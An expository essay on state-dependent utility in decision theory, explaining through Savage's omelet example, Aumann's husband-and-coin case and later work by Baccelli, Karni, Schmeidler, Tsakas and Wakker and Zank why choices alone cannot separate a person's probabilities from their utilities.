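# State-dependent utility and what choices can reveal about values

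## Reading beliefs and values from choices

In decision theory, utility is state-dependent when the value of an outcome to a person depends on the state of the world in which they receive it. For example, a hundred dollars may benefit a man less when he is gravely ill than when he is healthy. Economists who study insurance commonly assume state-dependent utility and, as Baccelli notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), it causes them no particular trouble. But it makes it much harder to infer what a person believes, and how much they value things, from their choices alone.

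Suppose someone would rather win money if it rains than win the same money if it stays dry. She presumably thinks rain is more likely, assuming the money is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. If it is worth more on a wet day, she may prefer the bet on rain even if she thinks rain is unlikely.

### States, outcomes and acts

Most of the vocabulary comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state describes everything the agent is uncertain about in a decision problem. An outcome is what the agent receives, which Savage called a "consequence" and other authors call a "prize" or "payoff". An act is an option, described as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. An event is any set of states.

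*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) revisits Savage's first example. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The outcomes below are Savage's. The numbers in brackets are utilities invented for illustration, and they measure how much the cook likes each outcome.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
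|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted (6) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that brings it about. For an act *f* and states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

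EU(*f*) = *p*(*s*₁)·*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + … + *p*(*s*ₙ)·*u*(*f*(*s*ₙ))

Suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 0.8 probability of being good. Using the saucer then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, compared with 8.0 for the bowl and 6.4 for throwing the egg away, so a cook who maximises expected utility uses the saucer. At a probability of 0.9, the bowl is better, at 9.0 to the saucer's 8.8. The two options have equal expected utility at a probability of 7/8.

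An observer who knew these utilities and saw the cook break the egg straight into the bowl could conclude that he thinks the egg is good with a probability of at least 7/8. If the observer knew the probability instead, the choice would reveal something about how much the cook dislikes washing saucers. Without knowing either, the observer cannot tell whether the cook is confident in the egg or just wants to avoid the washing. Savage knew that choices among three acts are far too few to settle the matter, and he hoped that a much larger set of acts would.

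### Why a bet should reveal a belief

According to Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, economists' usual reason for inferring people's beliefs from their preferences, rather than asking them, is that the inferred beliefs are the ones people are ready to act on. A broader methodological reason is the doctrine of "revealed preference", under which a scientist may speak of something unobservable in a person's mind, such as a belief, only if it corresponds to some observable pattern of choice. Statisticians and game theorists often take an agent's probabilities as given, and Baccelli explains that deriving probabilities from choice seemed to give all of these a behavioural basis at once.

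Bets are the natural way to measure beliefs because a bettor tries only to profit from how he thinks the world is going, not to change it. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote that a person's probability for an event is "revealed by the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet". In the simplest version, someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a probability of 0.3 for rain. This works only if the bettor is risk-neutral, meaning that each additional dollar is worth as much to him as the last.

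Frank Ramsey had taken a different approach in an essay published in 1931. He looked for an event that the agent does not care about in itself, which he called "ethically neutral", and on which the agent is as willing to bet one way as the other. Such an event has a probability of one half, which let Ramsey measure utilities and then other probabilities. An observer can see that the agent is indifferent between getting *x* if the event happens and *y* if not, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. But this indifference does not show that the prizes are worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. Baccelli rightly judges that Ramsey's starting point already assumes that utility does not depend on the state.

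### What Savage proved

Savage dropped the requirement of risk neutrality and derived probability and utility together. His agent ranks every act that one can build by attaching outcomes to states, including acts that nobody will ever offer. Savage proved that any such ranking that satisfies his postulates has an expected utility representation, which is a probability *p* and a utility *u* that together rank all acts as the agent does. In the theorem as he and most later authors state it, *p* is unique. The utility is unique except that one may multiply all utilities by the same positive number and add the same number to all of them. For example, doubling every number in the omelet table and adding three doesn't change the cook's choice.

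In the first of the proof's two stages, Savage used bets to rank events by how likely the agent thinks they are. A bet on an event *E* is an act that gives a better outcome if *E* occurs and a worse one if not. An agent who prefers a bet on *E* to a bet on *F*, with the same two outcomes at stake, counts as thinking *E* more likely than *F*. With enough states, only one probability function agrees with the whole ranking. Savage needed infinitely many states, so that he could divide events ever more finely.

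Once we know an agent's probabilities, we can work out their utilities. We assign utility 1 to a very good outcome and 0 to a very bad one. For any act ranked between them, we find an event such that the agent is indifferent between that act and receiving the good outcome if the event occurs and the bad one if it does not. The probability of that event is the utility of the act. If our cook is indifferent between a plain five-egg omelet and a 0.8 chance of the good outcome with a 0.2 chance of the bad one, the five-egg omelet has utility 0.8.

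Both stages use a constant outcome, one assumed to be worth the same in every state, as the unit of measurement. Savage also assumed that every outcome is available in every state. Gaifman and Liu point out that this is odd even in his omelet example, since it requires an act that yields a good six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten.

Several of the postulates are general consistency requirements. The best known is the sure-thing principle, by which the ranking of two acts does not depend on what their outcomes are in states where those outcomes are the same. This makes it possible to define what an agent prefers *given* an event, by comparing acts that differ only in states where the event occurs. The third and fourth postulates concern whether the value of an outcome may vary with the state.

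The third concerns the ranking of outcomes. If the agent prefers getting *x* for certain to getting *y* for certain, then he must also prefer *x* to *y* given any event, unless the event is null, meaning that he does not care which outcome an act gives there. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, give a counterexample in which someone who lives where it is usually freezing prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt, but prefers the shirt in the event of a heat wave. Everyone grants that if *x* is better than *y* in every state, then *x* is better overall. Savage also needed the converse, which Baccelli compares to a rule that a society may have a preference only if its members are unanimous.

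The fourth postulate concerns bets. If the agent would rather bet on *E* than on *F* when the prizes are $10 and nothing, he must also prefer to bet on *E* when they are $1,000 and $50, or a holiday and a day at work, provided he prefers the first prize in each pair. Otherwise the ranking of events could change with the prizes, and "more likely" would have no settled meaning. In effect, the agent must also have the same attitude to risk in every state. Baccelli therefore regards the postulate as a condition on the measuring technique, not a requirement of rationality. That seems correct, because it is not irrational to become more cautious with money after a bereavement.

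In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann obtained the same kind of representation more simply. In their framework an act assigns to each state a lottery with known odds, such as a spin of a fair roulette wheel, instead of a definite outcome. Because the odds are known, the framework needs only finitely many states, whereas Savage's needs infinitely many. The agent's ranking must satisfy the standard axioms for choice among lotteries, and the agent must rank lotteries the same way in every state. The observer can then find the agent's probability for an event by comparing it with known odds. If the agent is indifferent between a prize if it rains and a lottery that gives the same prize with a known 30 per cent chance whether or not it rains, his probability for rain is 0.3.

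### The husband and the coin

Aumann himself raised the difficulty with this in private correspondence with Savage. His *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) was published in a volume of essays by the economist Jacques Drèze. Karni and colleagues give the fullest summary. A man loves his wife so much that without her his life would be less "worth living". She falls ill and needs a routine but dangerous operation to survive. Someone offers the husband a choice between betting $100 on her survival and betting $100 on a coin flip. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because he could win the coin bet after she has died, when the $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him.

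An example from Baccelli illustrates the size of the error. The husband believes his wife has a one-half probability of surviving. A dollar is worth one unit of utility to him if she lives and half a unit if she dies. How much he values her life does not affect his choice between the bets, because neither bet changes her chance of survival.

- The bet on survival has an expected utility of ½ × 100 = 50.
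- The bet on the coin pays in half the cases in which she lives and half of those in which she dies, which comes to ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 50 = 37.5.

So he takes the bet on survival, which is worth 50 to him. A lottery that pays $100 with chance *r* is worth *r* × 75 to him, so he is indifferent between the two when *r* is 2/3. An observer using Anscombe and Aumann's method concludes that he gives his wife a two-thirds chance of surviving, when he believes it is one half. In Baccelli's version the mistake matters more, because the husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure and his wife wants his opinion before she decides whether to have the operation.

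Aumann's objection went beyond the odds coming out wrong. He argued that in such a case states and outcomes are so entangled that nothing counts as a consequence in Savage's sense, meaning something whose value does not depend on the state. Without such consequences, the observer has no unit in which to measure. Savage conceded in his reply that the problem was serious. His book had discussed a milder case, in which a picnicker must choose between a bathing suit and a tennis racquet without knowing where the picnic will be. He had handled that case by describing the outcomes more fully.

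The husband's grief only halves the worth of money, but grief could reduce it further. Baccelli imagines a local expert whom a foreigner consults about an election. She is sure that a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payment she could collect afterwards would matter to her. She will therefore bet nothing on him, and an observer who follows Savage would conclude that she gives his victory a probability of zero.

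Economists had worked on related questions before 1971. Kenneth Arrow brought state-dependent utility into the theory of insurance in 1953. In 1961, Drèze concluded that an observer can determine a person's probability for an event only where the person can choose that probability, for example by travelling by land to avoid a flight in bad weather. Arrow returned to insurance in 1974 and took the probabilities of the states as objectively given. According to Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), he did so because he held that no observations can uniquely separate a person's tastes from their beliefs when preferences vary with the state. Karni and Schmeidler replied that this depends on how far one may reasonably restrict behaviour, and looked for restrictions that would make the separation possible.

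### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The fur coat and the husband's bet are both called state-dependent utility, but they are different problems. With the coat, preferences vary with the state. The ranking of coat and shirt reverses with the weather, which violates Savage's third postulate, so no probability combined with a single utility for each outcome fits the agent's choices. An observer can see this reversal in the choices and so can tell that Savage's method does not apply. The observer can still look for a representation in which utility varies with the state. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler 1991) gives axioms for one within Savage's framework, but its probabilities are not unique.

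The husband's choices do not reveal that his utility depends on whether his wife lives or dies. He prefers more money to less in either case. His attitude to risk is also the same in both, because halving the worth of every dollar in one state does not change how he ranks gambles within that state. He satisfies all of Savage's postulates, so the observer infers a probability of two thirds, and nothing in the choices shows that it is wrong.

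Much of the literature on generalising Savage's theory deals with whether a state-dependent utility can fit choices that no state-independent utility fits, as in the case of the coat. Baccelli separates this from the question raised by the husband's case, which is whether a state-dependent utility can fit the choices equally well when a state-independent one already fits them. A short piece of algebra shows that one always can. Savage's uniqueness result therefore holds only among representations in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. If a dollar is worth the same to the husband whether or not the operation succeeds, the only probability of success that fits his choices is two thirds, but one half also fits them when combined with the utility he actually has.

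## How the same choices fit many beliefs and values

The probability of a state and the utility of an act's outcome in that state enter expected utility only as a product. If one factor goes down and the other goes up in proportion, the product stays the same, and so does every choice that depends on it.

### Trading probability against utility

Take an agent whose choices fit a probability *p* and a utility *u* that does not vary with the state. Each state *s* contributes *p*(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)) to the expected utility of an act *f*. Now choose any other probability *q* that is positive wherever *p* is. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*s*) changes nothing:

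*p*(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)) = *q*(*s*)·[*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)]·*u*(*f*(*s*))

The next step is to count the bracket as part of the utility. This gives a new utility for each state:

*v*ₛ(*x*) = [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)]·*u*(*x*)

The contribution of state *s* is now *q*(*s*)·*v*ₛ(*f*(*s*)), which is the same number as before. Adding up over the states gives

*p*(*s*₁)·*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + … + *p*(*s*ₙ)·*u*(*f*(*s*ₙ)) = *q*(*s*₁)·*v*₁(*f*(*s*₁)) + … + *q*(*s*ₙ)·*v*ₙ(*f*(*s*ₙ))

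Every act therefore has the same expected utility under *q* and *v* as under *p* and *u*, so the two pairs rank all acts alike. The derivation holds for any act *f*, so enlarging the set of acts cannot separate belief from value, as Savage had hoped it would.

The cook in the omelet example thought the egg had a 0.8 probability of being good. Suppose he instead thinks it is equally likely to be good or rotten. His choices stay the same if we multiply the utilities in the "good" column by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and those in the "rotten" column by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

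| Act | Good egg (probability 0.8) | Rotten egg (0.2) | Good egg (probability 0.5) | Rotten egg (0.5) | Expected utility under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 14.4 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | 6 | 8 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

A cook who is fairly confident that the egg is good will break it into the saucer, and so will a cook who thinks it equally likely to be good or bad but for whom everything at stake matters four times as much if the egg is good.

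The same method turns the observer's mistaken description of the husband into the true one. Lowering the probability that his wife survives from two thirds to one half, while keeping his choices the same, multiplies the worth of a dollar by 4/3 if she lives and by 2/3 if she dies. A dollar is then worth twice as much if she lives as if she dies, which matches his actual values.

### The general form

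Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the result in a more general form, which starts from a utility *u*ₛ that may already vary with the state. For any positive number *b* and any numbers *a*ₛ, one for each state, the new utility is

*v*ₛ(*x*) = *a*ₛ + *b*·[*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)]·*u*ₛ(*x*)

and the expected utility of every act becomes

EU_new(*f*) = *a* + *b*·EU_old(*f*), where *a* = *q*(*s*₁)·*a*₁ + … + *q*(*s*ₙ)·*a*ₙ

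The scale factor *b*ₛ, which multiplies *u*ₛ, measures how much the agent's gains and losses in that state count relative to those in other states. The level constant *a*ₛ measures how good the state is in itself. Because *a* and *b* are the same for every act, the ranking of acts does not change. Since *u*ₛ may vary with the state, the result also covers the owner of the fur coat, whose choices fit no state-independent utility.

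Level constants drop out because an act does not affect which state comes about, so the value the husband placed on his wife's life did not affect his bets. Tsakas points out that Savage's method would still find the right probabilities if the states differed only in how good they were in themselves, with an extra dollar worth the same in all of them. The observer therefore gets the husband's probabilities wrong only because his wife's death would change how much money is worth to him.

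### One half or one third

Baccelli applies the recipe to the kind of event Ramsey started from, where the agent is equally willing to bet either way, whatever the prizes. If utility does not depend on whether such an event *E* happens, *E* must have a probability of one half. But the same indifference is also consistent with a probability of one third, provided that utility is multiplied by 3/2 if *E* happens and by 3/4 if it does not.

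For example, suppose the constant utility function assigns 100 to outcome *x*, 40 to *y*, and 65 to *z*.

| Act | Probability ½, constant utility | Probability ⅓, rescaled utility |
|---|---|---|
| *x* if *E*, otherwise *y* | ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70 | ⅓ × 150 + ⅔ × 30 = 70 |
| *y* if *E*, otherwise *x* | ½ × 40 + ½ × 100 = 70 | ⅓ × 60 + ⅔ × 75 = 70 |
| *z* in either case | 65 | ⅓ × 97.5 + ⅔ × 48.75 = 65 |

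Only the ratio of the two factors matters for choice, so 1 and ½ would work as well as 3/2 and 3/4. Such a ratio could arise if the prizes were in a currency that would lose half its value unless *E* happened.

With suitable factors, *E* can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1, not just one third. Baccelli (2021) concludes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that, with finitely many states, every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms can be described as thinking all the states equally likely. Suppose one farmer bets as though rain had a probability of 0.9 and his neighbour as though it had a probability of 0.1. Both could think that rain has an even chance, if money is worth nine times as much to the first farmer in wet weather as in dry, and nine times as much to his neighbour in dry weather as in wet. The bets fit this description perfectly, so people who find it absurd, as most would,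 are relying on what they know about farmers and money.

Tsakas shows how the ambiguity arises in an ordinary insurance decision. A man lies paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious neurological condition, and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is risk-neutral. For a premium of $10,000 she can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. Buying would leave her $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he does not. Her indifference means that these two prospects balance:

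10,000 × *p*(recovers) × *g*₁ = 90,000 × *p*(paralysed) × *g*₂

Here *g*₁ is the worth of a dollar to her if he recovers, and *g*₂ its worth if he does not. If the two are equal, she gives him a 0.9 chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, because they could do more with it, she gives him a 9/11 chance, or about 0.82. If it is worth nine times as much, she thinks his chances are even. The observer has one equation with two unknowns, the odds of recovery and the relative worth of a dollar. Offering her other policies does not help, because each one gives the same equation.

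### What choices fix and what they leave open

The husband and his bets show what an observer can learn from a complete record of choices among acts.

| What the observer wants to know | Do choices fix it? | The husband's case |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent ranks acts | Yes | He prefers the bet on survival to the bet on the coin |
| How outcomes rank within a state, and how far apart they are | Yes | In either state, going from $0 to $50 is worth as much to him as going from $50 to $100 |
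| The decision weights of the states | Yes, up to a common multiple | Survival has twice the weight of death |
| The probabilities of the states | No | He may give his wife any chance of survival between 0 and 1 |
| How a gain in one state compares with a gain in another | No | A dollar may be worth more to him if she lives, or more if she dies |
| Which state the agent would rather be in | No | His bets would be the same if he hoped that she would die |

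Rescaling does not change the relative spacing of outcomes within a state. To compare the step from *x* to *y* with the step from *y* to *z*, the observer subtracts utilities and then divides one difference by the other. The subtraction cancels the level constant, and the division cancels the scale factor. Rescaling also does not change the agent's attitude to risk. Economists commonly measure this by how sharply the utility curve bends relative to its slope, and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor.

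A decision weight is the product of a state's probability and its scale factor. The husband's weights are ½ × 1 if his wife lives and ½ × ½ if she dies, a ratio of two to one. Any probability fits his choices as long as the scale factors keep that ratio. If he gives her a one-quarter chance of living, a dollar must be worth six times as much to him if she lives as if she dies. If he gives her a 0.9 chance, a dollar must be worth four and a half times as much to him if she dies as if she lives.

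Baccelli argues that choices essentially identify desires, since they fix the ranking of outcomes, the spacing between them and the attitude to risk, but leave beliefs almost wholly open. This is fair as a remark about what decision theorists usually want from a utility, which is how he offers it. But someone who wants to know what the husband cares about would surely also ask whether money would still mean anything to him as a widower, and we cannot learn that from his bets. Baccelli compares the problem to one in social choice theory, with states in place of persons. An economist may know how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another by that person's own standards and still have no common unit for comparing one person's gain with another's.

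The problem is worse for null states. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) point out that an agent may not care what an act yields in a state either because he thinks the state is impossible or because he thinks it is possible but finds every prize equally worthless there. They wanted to reserve the word "null" for the first case. We cannot tell the two cases apart from choices among acts, as the example of the election expert showed. If every outcome in a state has the same utility, the state adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act, whatever its probability.

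So choices do not even reveal which states the agent thinks possible. Baccelli shows that choices put only two limits on the probabilities of states. A state in which the agent cares about the outcome must have a probability above 0, and a null state must have a probability below 1. Choices also leave open how the agent ranks outcomes in a null state and how far apart he values them. He may have strong preferences there that never affect his choices because he gives the state probability 0.

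### Why learning does not help

The rival descriptions can still imply the same choices after the agent learns. An agent who starts with a probability of one half and one who starts with one third will have different probabilities after seeing the same evidence, but they will make the same choices as long as both use Bayes' rule and agree on how likely the evidence is in each state.

Let *L*(*s*) be the probability of the evidence if the state is *s*. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new probability for *s* is *L*(*s*)·*p*(*s*)/*p*(evidence), where *p*(evidence) is the overall probability that the agent gave to the evidence beforehand. An agent with probability *q* updates in the same way. Under *q* and *v*, the expected utility of an act after the evidence is the sum over all states of

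*L*(*s*)·*q*(*s*)·*v*ₛ(*f*(*s*)) / *q*(evidence)

The definition of *v* makes *q*(*s*)·*v*ₛ(*f*(*s*)) equal to *p*(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)). After conditioning on the evidence, each term in the expected utility of *f* under *q* and *v* is therefore the corresponding term under *p* and *u* multiplied by *p*(evidence)/*q*(evidence). That ratio is positive and the same for every state and act, so the ranking of acts is the same under both pairs. Level constants don't change the ranking either, since they still add the same amount to every act.

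Suppose that in Baccelli's example the agent sees evidence that has a probability of 0.6 if *E* happens and 0.2 if it does not. The probability of *E* rises from ½ to ¾ under the first pair and from ⅓ to ⅗ under the second. The act that gives *x* if *E* and *y* otherwise then has an expected utility of 85 under the first pair and 102 under the second. The reverse act has expected utilities of 55 and 66. Each expected utility under the second pair is 1.2 times its counterpart under the first, because the overall probability of the evidence is 0.4 under the first pair and ⅓ under the second, a ratio of 1.2.

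The odds on *E* were 1 to 1 under the first pair and 1 to 2 under the second, and they are now 3 to 1 and 3 to 2. Further evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, so the first will always be twice the second. If the evidence keeps favouring *E*, both probabilities approach 1 and the difference between them shrinks. But the two pairs still differ as much as before in how much the agent values gains when *E* happens compared with when it does not.

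The observer also cannot tell the two pairs apart by offering a bet on whether the evidence will turn up, even though the pairs give it different probabilities. If the prize has a utility of 1 under the constant utility, the bet's expected utility is 0.4 under the first pair. Under the second pair it is ⅓ × 0.6 × 3/2 + ⅔ × 0.2 × ¾, which is also 0.4, because the scale factors distort bets on the evidence just as they distort bets on *E*.

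Karni and Schmeidler showed in their 1991 paper that two rival priors lead to different posteriors but to the same preferences among acts once the agent has learned that an event occurred. They had already proved this with Karl Vind in 1983. Assuming that both pairs of prior and utility function share the same likelihoods makes the observer's task easier. If the worth of a prize may also depend on which evidence turns up, the pairs can differ in their likelihoods as well and still imply the same choices.

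### Stopping at the decision weights

If choices fix only the products of probability and utility, a theory of choice can be content with the products. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, take this course. They replace *p*(*s*)·*u*ₛ(*x*) with a single function *V*ₛ(*x*), the contribution that outcome *x* makes if the state is *s*, and rank acts by the sum

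*V*₁(*f*(*s*₁)) + … + *V*ₙ(*f*(*s*ₙ))

Mathematicians call a representation of this kind additively separable. For the cook, the possibility that the egg is good contributes 8 to the total for the bowl, 7.2 to the total for the saucer and 4.8 to the total for throwing the egg away. The possibility that it is rotten contributes 0, 1.4 and 1.6. The totals are still 8.0, 8.6 and 6.4, but the representation doesn't include the probability of a rotten egg.

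In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when such a sum exists. Suppose that the outcomes are amounts of money and that at least three of finitely many states are non-null. A sum of continuous functions, each rising with money in every non-null state, then represents an agent's choices exactly when the agent

- ranks all acts consistently,
- prefers more money to less in every non-null state,
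- does not reverse a strict preference when the amounts change only slightly, and
- obeys the sure-thing principle.

With only two non-null states, the theorem needs a further condition.

Debreu's theorem also shows that the functions for the states can be changed only by adding a constant to each one and multiplying them all by the same positive number. Dividing each function by its state's probability then gives exactly Tsakas's general form. So for states that are not null, scale factors and level constants account for every rival pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the choices.

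With infinitely many states, which Savage needed, the sum has to become something like an integral, and an integral needs a measure that gives each set of states its weight. The obvious measure is probability, which the theory is meant to do without. Wakker and Zank avoid this problem by attaching value functions to events instead of single states. The value of an act must equal the sum of the values of its parts, however one divides the states into finitely many events. They find the value of a complicated act by bounding it between simpler acts that have only finitely many outcomes, as one finds the area under a curve by fitting rectangles above and below it.

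According to Wakker and Zank, the conditions on choice that this requires amount to Savage's axioms without the fourth postulate, the one about bets. Herman Rubin had derived a representation for infinitely many states in 1987, also without separating probability from utility, but he used lotteries with known odds, as Anscombe and Aumann had. Wakker and Zank do not need lotteries, but they assume that the outcomes are sums of money and that more is always better. Their theorem therefore covers the husband's bets but not the choice between the coat and the shirt.

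An agent described in this way can still learn. When evidence arrives, multiplying each event's value function by the likelihood of the evidence given that event produces new functions that represent the agent's new preferences. Wakker and Zank conclude that Bayesian updating depends fundamentally on the sure-thing principle and that prior probabilities are a convenience. This is a convincing account of what an agent needs to choose and learn consistently. But it is less help to the surgeon's wife, who wants to know how likely she is to survive the operation. The value functions would predict every bet her husband might make on the operation, but nobody could derive a probability from them.

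## What Savage's axioms exclude and what they let through

Savage's third and fourth postulates are conditions on preferences, so they can rule out a state-dependent utility only if preferences reveal it. The fur coat owner's preferences reveal state dependence, but those of Aumann's husband do not.

Savage (1972), in the revised edition of his 1954 book *Foundations of Statistics*, introduced the idea of inferring a probability from a bet with the example of a person who has just taken a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox. We ask him to pick one, offer him a dollar if it proves good, and promise to exchange both eggs for two good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he presumably thinks it is more likely to be good. The promise ensures that he ends up with two good eggs in every case, so he would receive the dollar in the same circumstances whichever egg was bad. Nobody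 can make a similar promise to a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation, so a bet on whether she survives would pay him in different circumstances depending on the outcome.

### Four husbands

Baccelli varies how Aumann's husband would react to his wife's death. In every version, an amount of money *x* has utility *x* to him if she lives. Baccelli fixes the husband's true belief in advance, so that we can compare it with the belief an observer would infer from his bets.

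One formula covers all four versions. Let *p* be the husband's true probability that his wife survives. Let *k* be what winning a prize is worth to him after her death, relative to what winning it is worth if she lives. A bet on her survival is then worth *p* times the prize, and a bet on her death is worth (1 − *p*)·*k* times the prize. An observer who assumes that the prize is worth the same in both cases will treat the ratio of these two values as the husband's odds, and will infer

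probability of survival = *p* / (*p* + *k*·(1 − *p*))

This is correct if *k* is 1.

| Husband | Utility of *x* if she dies | True *p* | *k* | Inferred probability | Postulate that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | 1/10 for a $100 prize, 1/3 for a $9 prize | 10/11 or 3/4 | Fourth |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 2/3 | −1 | 2 | Third |
| Devastated | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | None |
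| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | None |

Without his wife's support, the cautious husband would give up his ambitious projects and take fewer risks with money. His preferences break the fourth postulate, which requires that the event he would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Baccelli compares a bet on the wife's death, which the husband thinks has a one-half chance, with a bet on a narrower event that can happen only if she lives and has a one-tenth chance. We might imagine the narrower event is that she is home by Friday. With a $100 prize, the bet on the narrower event has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death has ½ × √100 = 5, so he prefers the first. With a $9 prize the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the bet on her death.

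Savage considered a person who changes his bet when the prize goes from a penny to a dollar. He attributed the change to the penny not being worth much thought, and dealt with it by treating thinking as effortless. But the cautious husband may think equally hard about both prizes and still switch. An observer who offered only $100 prizes would get an orderly ranking of events and conclude that the husband thinks survival ten times as likely as death. The observer would discover the mistake only by changing the prize.

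If his wife died, the ascetic husband would spend the rest of his life in prayer and would rather have less money than more. He thinks she will probably live, so he still prefers more money on balance, and a certain dollar has an expected utility of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for him. This reversal of preference given her death breaks the third postulate. The expected utility of a ticket that pays a dollar if she dies is −1/3, while that of a ticket on an impossible event is 0. If these values measured his beliefs, he would think her death less likely than something that cannot happen. He would also pay up to two dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if she lives, which gives the inferred "probability" of 2, because he would be glad to be rid of the money if she died.

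Yet the ascetic husband satisfies the fourth postulate. His *k* is −1 whatever the prize, so changing the prizes never changes the order in which he ranks events. As far as Baccelli knows, nobody had pointed out that an agent can break the third postulate without breaking the fourth. Decision theorists often call the third "ordinal" state-independence and the fourth "cardinal", which suggests that anyone who satisfies the fourth must also satisfy the third. Baccelli thinks they overlooked the case because economists have little interest in people who want less money. The difference is also harder to see in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, because one condition, that the agent rank lotteries the same way in every state, excludes both husbands.

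Some decision theorists have tried to recover probabilities for agents like these by weakening the two postulates. Karni and Schmeidler, for instance, looked at agents who satisfy the fourth only within each of several groups of states. Baccelli describes an agent for whom this approach fails. The agent's utility for an amount of money *x* is *x* in the first of four events, −*x* in the second, √*x* in the third and −√*x* in the fourth. The third postulate holds within each group if we group the first event with the third and the second with the fourth, because the agent wants more money throughout one group and less throughout the other. The fourth holds within each group if we instead group the first event with the second and the third with the fourth. Neither grouping satisfies both postulates. Baccelli conjectures that nobody can derive this agent's probability within Savage's framework.

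### How a half becomes two thirds

The downhearted husband would enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death. He satisfies every postulate because his *k* is positive and the same for all prizes. In the first section, an observer using known odds inferred from his choices a two-thirds chance that his wife would survive. Savage's method, which uses only bets on events, gives the same probability.

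Baccelli represents the states as points on a line from 0 to 1. The husband's probability that the true state lies in any stretch of the line equals its length. The operation succeeds if the state lies in the first half and fails if it lies in the second. Suppose the observer offers a $100 bet on each of three events.

| Event | His true probability | Worth of $100 to him there | Value of the bet |
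|---|---|---|---|
| State between 0 and ¼ (she lives) | ¼ | 100 | 25 |
| State between ¼ and ½ (she lives) | ¼ | 100 | 25 |
| State between ½ and 1 (she dies) | ½ | 50 | 25 |

The husband is equally willing to bet on any of the three events. Exactly one of them must happen, so the observer gives each a probability of one third. His wife lives in two of them, so the observer concludes that she has a two-thirds chance of surviving.

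Every step here follows from Savage's definitions, and changing the prize will not expose the error as it did with the cautious husband. Savage also could not have excluded the case by adding a postulate. The postulate would have to require that the husband be indifferent between having $100 with his wife alive and $100 with his wife dead. No two acts in Savage's framework offer him that choice, because no act determines whether she lives. For this reason Baccelli describes state-independent utility as an assumption that goes beyond the third and fourth postulates and that Savage could make only implicitly.

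### Thought impossible, or past caring

Savage's axioms also allow the devastated husband's preferences, but for a different reason. Nothing would matter to him after his wife's death, so he is indifferent between $100 and nothing if she dies. This would normally violate the third postulate, under which a preference between two outcomes cannot turn into indifference once we condition on an event. But the postulate exempts null events, and her death counts as null because he is indifferent to what he gets if she dies.

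Savage treated "null" as meaning that the person considers the event "virtually impossible". Karni and Schmeidler distinguished two kinds of null event, which Baccelli names. An event is *cognitively* null if the agent gives it no probability, and *conatively* null if he thinks it may happen but does not care what he receives if it does. Imagine two surgeons whose wives face the same operation. The first is certain that his wife will live, and would value money as much as ever if she died. The second thinks his wife's chances are even, and would value nothing if she died. Both will pay any price below a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if she lives, and neither will pay a cent for a ticket that pays if she dies. The first expects a sure profit, while the second profits if his wife lives and would not care about the lost money if she died. A decision theorist who inferred their beliefs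 from these bets would conclude that both men are certain their wives will survive.

Savage did recognise, in one special case, that an event can be null because the agent does not care what happens in it. If all the states together form a null event, the agent is indifferent between all acts, and it would be absurd to say that he thinks everything impossible. Savage took such a person to be one who "simply doesn't care what happens to him". He called the case pathological and excluded it with his fifth postulate, which requires that the agent prefer at least one outcome to another. Baccelli replies that what can be true of all the states together can be true of some of them. This seems right, since a man who can be indifferent to everything that could happen to him can surely be indifferent to everything that could happen to him as a widower.

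Savage could not have solved the problem by extending the fifth postulate to every event, because then no agent could regard any describable event as impossible. The extension would also contradict the rest of his theory, which requires that the agent be able to divide events ever more finely. Each single state is therefore null, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board.

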